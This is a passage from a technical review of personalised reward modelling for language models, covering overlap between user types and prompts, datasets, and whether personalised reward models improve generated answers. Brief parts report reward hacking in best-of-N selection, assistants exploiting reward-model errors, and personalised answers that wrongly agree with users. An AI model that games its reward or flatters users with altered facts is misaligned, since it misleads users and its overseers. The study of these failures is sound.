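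Expertise is a confounder because it influences both the prompts people send and the answers they choose. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt and its two responses as the treatment, and the user's choice as the outcome. Assigning prompts and responses to users at random would remove the confounding, as random assignment does in a drug trial. Experts and lay users might still prefer different answers, but they would be judging the same prompts, so the developer could measure the difference directly.

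If users write their own prompts, the developer can instead record each user's type and estimate preferences separately for each type. This works only if type accounts for every link between what people ask and what they like, and if the data satisfy a condition called overlap:

0 < P(prompt and responses | type) < 1

Overlap requires every type of user to have some chance of seeing every combination of a prompt and two responses. In the example, lay users have no chance of seeing a prompt about drug interactions, so overlap fails.

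Even when both types of user have judged the same prompts, one type may have supplied too few comparisons to be useful. If experts supply 980 of 1,000 comparisons about drug interactions and lay users supply 20, the developer can estimate how often experts prefer detail to within about 3 percentage points, but the estimate for lay users could easily be wrong by 20 points.

### Overlap in features instead of exact texts

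Taken literally, no chatbot dataset satisfies the overlap condition. Few people ever send exactly the same prompt, and most datasets have only one person's judgement of each pair of responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with their underlying features. A prompt's features might include its topic and the type of task, and a response's features might include its accuracy, length and tone. If these features capture everything that affects people's preferences, overlap is needed only between features:

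0 < P(prompt features and features of both responses | type) < 1

A lay user who has never asked about warfarin and ibuprofen may have asked about two other drugs, and the answer they preferred then is evidence of which answer they would prefer for warfarin and ibuprofen.

The data must cover combinations of features as well as each feature separately, because what makes a response good depends on the prompt. The best summary is usually more concise than the best story, so someone's choices between summaries may not predict well how long they would like a story to be.

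Methods that give each user a vector of weights, such as LoRe and PReF, deal with gaps in the data by assuming that the same weights apply to every prompt. If the shared features reflect how the value of detail changes with the topic, a lay user's choices about headaches can predict that user's choices about drug interactions. If they don't, the prediction may be wrong, and the user's history won't show the error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so extra assumptions or data from several settings can sometimes make up for missing overlap.

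### How missing combinations reduce accuracy

Features of responses often occur together. Answers to professional questions tend to be formal, and complete answers are seldom brief. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined an artificial reward

r = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction-following

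and labelled the response with the higher reward as preferred. The reward models saw the texts and the labels but not the scores. Each of the four training sets contained 15,000 pairs, and the sets differed in how strongly a lead in truthfulness went with a lead in instruction-following. The shifted test used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

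| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting training pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column follows from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which assumes that score differences are normally distributed. Only conflicting pairs show which feature matters more, because a response that is better in both respects wins whatever the weights are. As the correlation rises, the model has fewer conflicting pairs to learn from, so it estimates the features' relative weights less reliably.

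Ordinary testing would barely have revealed the problem, because accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on similar pairs, compared with 6.7 on shifted pairs. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would normally face. Correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns, because accuracy was 4.8 points lower on shifted pairs even without any correlation. This is probably because the two responses are closer in overall reward when their strengths conflict. The experiment used one reward for everyone, so it shows a weakness of pooled models too, but the shortage of conflicting pairs will usually be worse within each user type, which has less data.

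### What happens when users' aims and prompts coincide

The other experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar includes different types of labeller. It uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, whose helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from quite different prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels that show which response would win by the other criterion. This made it possible to simulate people with either objective judging either kind of prompt. The experiment varied

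ρ = P(kind of prompt matches the labeller's objective)

At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, people who care about helpfulness see only the helpfulness prompts. At ρ = 0.5, people's objectives are unrelated to which prompts they see.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models, each on 30,000 comparisons divided equally between the two objectives. All three received the labeller's objective. The base model feeds it into a single network along with a numerical representation of the text. The multihead model first extracts features from the text without using the objective, then scores them with a separate output network for each objective. The adversarial model adds another network that tries to guess the objective from those features. Its feature extractor and output networks minimise

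error in predicting choices − λ · error in guessing the objective

while the guessing network tries to reduce its own error. This pushes the feature extractor to discard clues about which kind of prompt it is reading and keep whatever helps to predict choices. Accuracy on new prompts was as follows:

| ρ | Base, mismatched prompts | Multihead, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, matched prompts |
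|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

Without overlap (ρ = 1), every model scored below 55% on mismatched prompts, where guessing would score 50%. The adversarial model was the worst of the three, although it was the best at every other value of ρ. Its architecture helped when there were some mismatched examples to learn from, but could not replace them. Accuracy on matched prompts was highest when overlap was weakest, so a developer who tested only on more data of the same kind would not have detected the poor accuracy on mismatched prompts.

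A modest amount of mixing helped the adversarial model a great deal. At ρ = 0.8, where 6,000 of the 30,000 comparisons were mismatched, it reached 61.3%. This was about three-quarters of the improvement from no overlap to fully random prompts, and its result on matched prompts fell by only half a point. The base model got about a third of its possible improvement from the same data. If two kinds of prompt are equally common, half of all randomly assigned prompts would match the labeller's objective by chance. To make 20% of prompts mismatched, a developer would therefore need to randomise 40% of them or deliberately swap 20%.

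These results probably overstate how well a real system could do, because the models were told each labeller's objective. A deployed assistant would normally have to infer it, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. They also didn't test a pooled model that lacked the objective, so the experiment shows how personalised reward models fail without overlap, but not whether a common model would have done better on the same prompts.

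### Several annotators on the same prompt

Overlap in features is only as good as the features. A more direct approach is to have several people judge the same responses to the same prompt, since differences between prompts then can't explain why they disagree. Few datasets allow this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment partly to fill the gap, and compare it with two older datasets:

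| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links choices to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts. HelpSteer2 could also be considered the first. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), it originally included only the average of five annotators' scores, but a later release includes each annotator's scores.

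Even when several annotators judge the same prompt, they may not include every type of user. If a type makes up 10% of annotators, a random group of ten will include nobody of that type 35% of the time. Two types can also both be well represented on a topic even if no two people judge the same prompt. A developer needs this overlap between types to predict preferences, while repeated judgements of the same prompt help to check whether the types really disagree.

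However, raters can disagree on shared prompts because of random error rather than lasting differences between them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), about three raters scored each of 1,761 prompt-response pairs on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. But suppose all raters had the same opinion of a response, and each gave the corresponding score 60% of the time, a score one point too high 20% of the time, and a score one point too low 20% of the time. Three raters would still fail to agree in 77% of cases. The 85.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of lasting differences between people.

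Asking some annotators the same question twice gives a better measure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that, if a person's repeated answers are independent apart from that person's lasting preference,

disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's repeated answers = τ / 2

where τ is the part of the disagreement that persists. It is 0 if everyone chooses at random, and 1 if half of annotators always choose one response and half always choose the other.

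Measuring τ separately for each prompt would take a lot of data. The paper's guarantee for deciding whether τ is above or below a threshold 0.1 away from its true value requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single judgements per prompt at 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures, and the paper's simulations needed far fewer. Still, most developers would do better to average over many prompts of the same kind. For medical prompts, the average would show whether people disagree about the answers in general, but not whether they disagree about any particular one.

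Consistency is an important but limited test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. But the paper also describes a problem that repeated questions would miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each will answer consistently, and they will seem to have different preferences when they are answering different questions. Clearer instructions would then be a better remedy than personalisation.

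### Responses that differ enough to reveal a preference

People can express only the preferences that the available responses allow. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the data won't show the main disagreement between these groups, even if every type of user judges the prompt thousands of times.

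To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

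The analysis focused on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family and deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension, and a person's score was the average across their choices. Zhang and colleagues then generated answers to the same prompts with 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge where those answers fell on the two dimensions.

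People's scores varied widely within each country, while the models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and oriented towards self-expression. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as matched by the models if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension, and only 41% did. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The tested models included Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results may not hold for the latest ones.

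The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so the 41% figure does not mean that the other 59% of people disliked the models' answers. Participants picked the default answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four options. Leaving these choices out also makes people's scores noisier. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a typical American's score on each would rest on roughly three choices. If everyone chose at random, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.24, so some of the apparent variety must be chance.

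The survey found little difference between countries on these everyday prompts, although the two dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Nationality would therefore be a poor way to define types of user here, but people within each country do seem to disagree with each other.

The more important result for data collection is that a set of candidate responses covered traditional and survival values more often when the model generated the responses together. When a model generated four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, on average across models. Zhang and colleagues then asked for all four answers at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named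 neither. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

Better coverage reduces the amount of data needed from each user. To see ten sets that include a traditional answer, a user would have to judge about 67 sets under independent sampling but only 17 under negatively correlated sampling. A developer who assumes every comparison is informative when calculating how many are needed could easily collect too few.

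Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn each of the four values from the different kinds of candidate set. They took prompts from PRISM, had a GPT-4o judge pick the response that best fitted a given value, and trained Llama models on the choices. The same judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. These are the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and DPO:

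| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Drawing on 21 models increased coverage much less than asking one model for varied answers. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt. The judge both acted as a perfectly consistent user and marked the results, so the win rates measure what a model can learn from the data, not how satisfied people would be.

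PRISM's participants were internationally diverse, yet models learned little about traditional values from its responses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a dataset can have diverse participants but let them express only a narrow range of opinions. If a personalised model barely beat a pooled one in earlier results on PRISM, users may have similar tastes, or the responses may have given them little chance to show their differences.

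### Collecting evidence where it is missing

The simplest way to avoid confounding is to assign some prompts to users at random. A company can occasionally show its customers a comparison from a shared pool, or pay annotators to judge one. In Community Alignment, annotators began with prompts that the researchers supplied and then wrote their own, so the dataset has shared prompts for comparing people and personal ones that are closer to ordinary use.

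When prompts are assigned at random, people may judge other people's questions differently from their own. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their survey. A lay user who has no reason to ask about drug interactions may have no settled view about how much detail the answer should contain, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people often construct such preferences on the spot. It therefore makes sense to assign prompts that the user might plausibly send, and to check whether their choices on these prompts resemble their choices on similar prompts of their own.

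*PLURAL* (2026) compares its own dataset of values in different countries with Community Alignment, but uses only the prompts that Community Alignment's annotators wrote themselves, because the shared prompts supplied to them might not bring out people's values. This is reasonable for studying what people in a country care about, but it again confounds differences between users with differences between prompts. The shared prompts also avoid sensitive topics, including physical health and politics, so they can't show how experts and lay users differ on medical questions.

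Before personalising, a developer can measure overlap by sorting prompts into kinds and counting how many comparisons each type of user has made for each kind. The count should include only comparisons whose responses differ in the relevant way. If lay users made 20 comparisons about drug interactions but only three included a plain-language answer, only those three are useful. The developer can also train a model to predict the user's type from the prompt alone. For prompts where it can do so almost with certainty, the data contain little about which responses other types of user would prefer.

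Both checks require the user types to be known already. Methods that infer types from people's choices can go wrong when different types see few of the same prompts, because users who seem to share a preference may only be asking about the same topic. EM-DPO assumes that all types are equally likely to receive each prompt. If experts and lay users ask about different things, that assumption fails, and the same choices could fit either two types of user or one type whose preferences depend on the prompt.

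Developers can also choose which responses to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs that differ in only one feature, so that the user's choice can be attributed to that feature. In the medical example, developers would show both experts and lay users two equally accurate answers about drug interactions, one with more technical detail.

Asking people to explain their choices is another way to separate features that usually occur together. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot learning to pick up boxes. If the user always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the choices don't show whether size or colour matters, but a short remark about size resolves the ambiguity. Their method splits the reward into one part related to the stated reason and one unrelated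 to it, and trains the related part to account for the choice. On data distributed differently from the training data, its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the comparison methods.

That result comes from robotics tasks in which a single reason was often enough. People may find it harder to say why they prefer one chatbot answer to another, and their explanations may be incomplete. But even a rough explanation could help with the medical example. An expert who writes "I need the exact doses for my patients" is describing a personal need, while one who writes "this question can't be answered safely without the doses" is suggesting that lay users should get the detail too. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons, so researchers can test how well this works for chatbots.

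Where overlap remains poor, the safest policy is to personalise only the kinds of prompt for which there is enough evidence about the user's type, and to give the common response to the rest. A lay user might then get a tailored answer about headaches and the standard one about drug interactions. How much effort to spend on closing such a gap depends on how often users of that type send those prompts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. If lay users rarely ask about drug interactions, better data would improve their average answer very little, but a misunderstood answer could do enough harm to justify collecting the data.

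## Whether personalised training changes the answers users receive

A developer can have plenty of data on a user, covering the right kinds of prompt, and still give that user the same answers as everyone else. A personalised reward model helps users only if it improves the text they receive. Most research on these models measures only how well they predict choices between existing responses.

### Three measures of success

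Rezk and colleagues separate three measures. Reward accuracy is the usual one:

reward accuracy = share of a user's comparisons in which r_u(x, preferred response) > r_u(x, rejected response)

Policy accuracy replaces the reward with the score the system uses to generate text. In reward-guided decoding, this score is the response's log probability under the base policy plus λ times its total reward. The third measure, output quality, compares newly generated text with what the user wanted.

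Even if a reward model ranks two responses correctly, the decoding score may not, and the user may not receive a better answer. Suppose the base policy gives the preferred response a log probability of −20 and the rejected one −14, while their total rewards are 3 and 1. The reward model ranks them correctly, but with a reward weight of λ = 1, the decoding scores are −17 and −13, so the system still favours the rejected response. Reversing the order requires λ above 3, and a larger λ also gives more weight to the reward model's mistakes. Even if the decoding scores rank these two responses correctly, the policy may generate a third that the user likes less than either.

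### Predicting choices and guiding the policy

Rezk and colleagues first tested summaries of Reddit posts from the TLDR dataset, with users who each had one of two style preferences. Ten people supplied about 2,100 comparisons each for training. Another 31 people, new to the system, had 100 each, divided between fitting and testing. These are the results with the largest base policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters:

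| Guidance | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| None | – | 64.6% |

LoRe kept almost all of its accuracy when it guided the policy and beat both the pooled reward model and the unguided policy by more than 16 points. Its policy accuracy was also about 81% with the two smaller base policies. The separate networks predicted more choices correctly than the pooled model but were much worse at guiding the policy. PAL had the highest reward accuracy, 87.0%, but does not support this kind of guided decoding.

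Across methods, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward accuracy and policy accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the base policy. At 0.08, a random pair of methods has the same order on both measures 54% of the time, and at 0.31, about 66%. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few methods.

The comparison with the unguided policy may also be slightly unfair. The published formulas divide the unguided score, but not the guided scores, by the length of the response. Every extra token lowers a sum of log probabilities, so if the code follows the formulas, guided scores favour shorter responses. This could partly explain why most guided methods did worse than no guidance, though not why LoRe did so much better.

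On PRISM, where 139 new users had about 15 comparisons each, every personalised reward model had lower reward accuracy than the best pooled one. The earlier figures of 77.9% for the pooled model and 74.3% for PReF use only one test comparison per user, because measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of compute. With 139 comparisons, chance alone could move a result by about seven points in either direction. On the full test set, the pooled model scored 64.5% and PReF 62.7%. The order is the same, but both scores are much lower than on the smaller test.

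Personalisation did little for policy accuracy on PRISM either. The pooled model scored 64.5% with each of the four base policies. VPL ranged from 66.4% with the smallest policy to 63.8% with the largest, within the margin of error of the pooled score. LoRe and PReF scored lower, between 56% and 60%.

Several differences between the tests could explain why LoRe succeeded on TLDR and failed on PRISM. TLDR's users had two clear style preferences, while PRISM's disagreed in many ways. New users on TLDR had about seven times as many comparisons. TLDR's prompts all asked for the same task, while PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and seldom judged the same responses. The tests also used different families of language model. Rezk and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so we can't tell from their study which mattered. The number of comparisons probably doesn't explain everything,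 since 15 choices should be enough to tell two opposed types of user apart. Rerunning TLDR with 15 comparisons per user would test this.

PReF's earlier success on PRISM came from simulated choices, whereas Rezk and colleagues used about 27,000 real ones. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many users to judge the same responses, so they had a language model choose on behalf of PRISM's participants. Rezk and colleagues examined that dataset and found exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs of responses. The model based its choices on a description of each person, which probably made them easier to predict than real choices. Rezk and colleagues also had to modify PReF to score one response at a time, which may have affected its results.

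### Comparing outputs with what users wrote

To measure output quality directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. In each comparison, the preferred response is the author's own title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The system then writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the author's title, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 126 new users had about 49 comparisons each. With a base policy of 7 billion parameters, the results were:

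| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| Random examples from the user | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples from the user | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in reward accuracy, but the titles generated with their guidance were equally close to the ones the authors wrote. PReF's reward model was barely more accurate than chance, yet titles generated with its guidance still scored slightly above unguided ones. The small improvement from guidance may therefore come more from the decoding procedure than from anyone's preferences.

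The pooled model's 85% reward accuracy on Pref-LaMP is less surprising than it looks, because someone who has never heard of the author can often pick the right title by checking which one describes the abstract. Reward accuracy on this benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how well a model captures personal taste, although the comparison with the authors' own titles is still informative.

A common test of reward-guided systems, in which the reward model scores its own guided outputs against unguided ones, would have hidden the problem. When Rezk and colleagues ran this test on titles, the pooled model scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time. GenARM, a pooled model designed to score individual tokens, did so 99.8% of the time, although its guided titles were slightly further from the authors' titles than the unguided ones were. A policy guided by a reward model will produce text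 that the reward model scores highly, whether or not users like it. None of the three possible shortcuts (reward accuracy, policy accuracy and these win rates) correlated positively with ROUGE-1 at any model size.

These results come from small models. The reward model for Pref-LaMP had half a billion parameters and the largest policy had 7 billion, probably far fewer than leading assistants have. Writing paper titles is also an unusual task, because the ideal output is whatever the user would have written. People often ask an assistant for something they couldn't write themselves, such as an answer to a medical question, and the best response may not resemble their own writing.

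### Examples in the prompt

The best results on Pref-LaMP came from putting eight of the user's past comparisons in the prompt, with no reward model at all. This worked only for the larger base policies:

| Base policy | No examples | Best personalised reward model | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

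Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieving relevant examples of the user's own writing for any model with at least 3 billion parameters, but they did not test examples from other people. Good titles on related topics might help a model write a new one regardless of who wrote them, so some of the three-point lead that retrieved examples had over the best reward model may not come from personalisation. Half of that lead came from retrieving relevant examples instead of picking the user's examples at random, which suggests that topic matters a good deal.

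*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025) was much less favourable about prompting. It tested whether models could infer preferences from a user's past feedback when any candidate response could be the best one, depending on the user. Off-the-shelf models struggled both to predict preferences and to write suitable responses. Fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and the paper calls fine-tuning "almost necessary". Barreto and colleagues had a similar result when they put past choices in the prompt.

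The two results may be compatible because the examples contain different information. A title that the author wrote gives the model something to imitate, whereas a choice between two responses written by someone else shows only which one the user liked better, and the model has to infer why. Models can also score better on Pref-LaMP by recognising generally good answers, which the counterfactual test prevents.

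Developers can train a model to make better use of such examples. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a language model on synthetic preferences to infer a user's reward from a few labelled choices, and report that this carries over to real users. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues avoid fine-tuning by giving the model a prompt with fewer than ten examples per user, plus its own unsuccessful attempts and explanations of what was wrong with them. This method also achieved favourable win rates, so fine-tuning isn't always necessary to imitate a user's style.

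### Evidence that personalised training can help

The most direct evidence is PReF's 67% win rate with real volunteers, although that test did not include a pooled model. Unlike reward accuracy, the win rate measures what people thought of new text. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their weights, and then 15 more that served as the test, without knowing about the switch. PReF's basis functions were useful for real people even though it had learned them entirely from simulated users.

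Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with prompting, using instructions that PRISM's participants had written for their own ideal assistant. Answers prompted by those instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. A language model judged the answers on the participants' behalf. PReF had an advantage over the written instructions because it had learned from choices made by simulated users of the same kind.

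A second group of results concerns training the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards:

advantage of response i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-GRPO, which replaces the group mean and standard deviation used in GRPO with those of all past rewards for the user's preference cluster. Suppose a cluster's rewards have averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the policy now writes four responses with rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. GRPO discourages the second response, with an advantage of −0.63, because its reward is below the group's average of 0.40. P-GRPO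 gives it an advantage of +0.5 because its reward is above the cluster's past average of 0.30.

An 8-billion-parameter model correctly picked the next film a person would watch 75.7% of the time after P-GRPO training and 71.9% after GRPO. The gap is smaller in another set of the paper's results, 65.8% against 63.8%. Both versions saw the user's profile and viewing history, so the gain comes from the training method. The gain disappeared when cluster labels were assigned at random, which suggests that the clusters had captured real differences between users. VPL was almost as accurate on average, at 75.3%, but the gap between its best- and worst-served clusters was 23 points, compared with 11 for P-GRPO.

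Generated text improved less. With the same model, ROUGE-1 rose by 1.9 points on synthetic reviews, 0.6 on book reviews and 3.1 on descriptions of music. A language model that judged the last two tasks preferred P-GRPO's text in every cluster. The clusters for book reviews were the star ratings, so that test separated favourable from unfavourable reviews more than it separated types of user. Wang and colleagues calculated rewards by comparing outputs with what users had watched or written, so training did not depend on a reward model's predictions of their preferences. This may partly explain why P-GRPO improved outputs when most of the reward models tested by Rezk and colleagues did not.

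Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether information about a user helps a model identify the answer that user prefers. For each of 2,830 questions, they had a language model write one answer that covered the points the person asking cared about and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though those that avoided the points scored slightly lower. Without information about the user, the best model identified the preferred answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. When told which points mattered to the user, the same model was right 98–99% of the time.

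Inferring those points from a user's history was harder. General reward models became less accurate when given the raw history. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely concerns, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no history.

The benchmark also provides a small test of whether reward accuracy predicts output quality. Each of six general reward models, without access to user profiles, was used to select the best of 16 responses and then as the reward for reinforcement learning. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The older benchmarks that the paper tested reached at most 0.14, but with only six models, even 0.37 is weak evidence of any relationship. The reward model that came last on the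 benchmark produced the second-best answers in both tests. Reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models made the policy's answers worse, on average, than before training. The training had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, which probably made this more likely.

### Choosing among more candidates

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, studied when best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks among complete answers, helps with personalisation. If N is the number of candidates, they approximate the average quality of the chosen one by

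μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here μ is the candidates' average quality, σ is how much their quality varies, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. For a perfect selector (ρ = 1), going from 5 candidates to 30 increases the gain by about 45%, so each extra candidate helps less than the last. More candidates make no difference if ρ is zero, and they make the chosen answer worse if ρ is negative.

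Zhang and He tested this on headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts, measuring quality by similarity to the user's own text. The average correlation concealed two kinds of failure. In one, which Zhang and He call user-level collapse, a reward model trained on one user's data sometimes gave all candidates nearly the same score. On product reviews, this happened to 25% of users with separate reward models and to none with a pooled model. It was most common for users whose candidates were all about equally good, because a model trained to minimise squared error can then get a low error by always predicting the average.

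The other failure is that on some prompts the reward model's scores correlate negatively with quality, so worse candidates tend to score higher. For paper titles, this happened on 46% of prompts with the pooled model and 37% with separate models. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but the pooled model's 46% looks more like random scoring than a consistent preference for bad titles, because random scores would correlate negatively on about half of all prompts.

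If α is the share of users with collapsed reward models and β the share of prompts with a negative correlation, the effective correlation is

(1 − α) · [(1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋|]

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the good and bad prompts. Across the five tasks it was 0.20 for the pooled reward model and 0.19 for separate ones. Separate models fitted some users better, but their failures with other users cancelled out the benefit.

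Zhang and He's remedy is a reward model that predicts a variance v as well as a quality score m for each candidate. If y is the true quality, the main part of its training loss is

½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

When the model cannot predict a candidate's quality, it can raise the variance v, though this makes the first term larger. The example then changes the predicted score less, because the gradient with respect to m is (m − y)/v. An error of 0.2 gives a gradient of 20 when the variance is 0.01, but only 5 when it is 0.04. Unpredictable examples therefore push the model less towards a constant score or a misleading pattern. The variance matters only during training, and the system picks the candidate with the highest m.

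With this change, the share of collapsed users fell from 15% to zero on average, and the share of prompts with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. The effective correlation rose to 0.61. With 30 candidates, the new reward model achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement a perfect selector would have made, depending on the task. The policy that generated the candidates already had examples of the user's writing in its prompt, so this improvement was in addition to the effect of those examples.

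The tests covered only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories on each benchmark, and each user needs a separately trained reward model. A new user who has made only a few choices could not benefit in the same way. The main comparison also lacks a pooled reward model trained with the new loss, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training a separate model for each user.

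*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested this more directly by giving each user someone else's fitted parameters, which should make a method's choices worse if it depends on knowing the individual. The study used PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe and other methods to choose among 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. For every trained method, the swap changed the average similarity between the chosen explanations and the user's own text by less than 0.1 points out of 100. The model that wrote the explanations had already seen the user's profile, so choosing among them could add little further personalisation. Each user had supplied at most eight past interactions for fitting, and longer histories might have made the parameters more useful.

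The method of choosing among candidate answers still mattered in these tests. General reward models achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement from choosing among 64 candidates, and on some tasks they did no better than random choice. A small ranking model shared by all users, trained to identify the candidate closest to the user's own text, achieved between 12% and 66%. A developer whose prompts already include a profile should therefore try a better shared selector first, and use the swap test before fitting and storing separate parameters for each user.

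## Errors and flattery caused by personalisation

Information about a user can change answers that should be the same for everyone. A doctor and a lay user may want different explanations of a drug interaction, but whether the drugs interact doesn't depend on who is asking. A common model receives only the prompt, so users can influence the facts it gives only through how they phrase the question. A personalised assistant might give these two users different facts even if its profile of each is accurate, so this problem is separate from misrouting.

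A common model is also easier to test. To check 1,000 factual questions, a developer needs 1,000 answers from a common model but 200,000 from an assistant that might respond differently to each of 200 profiles. Checking a few of one user's answers doesn't help much, because if personalisation spoils 5% of them, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no errors. The user's own ratings may not reveal the problem either, because people can like an answer that wrongly agrees with them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) says that reward models learned from limited, narrow feedback are more likely to overfit, and that the assistant may then exploit the reward models' mistakes.

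Pooled training has an advantage where users share a standard. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a single reward model trained on many users' choices can learn their common safety standard, though it may also learn tastes that only some of them have.

### Agreement with a known user

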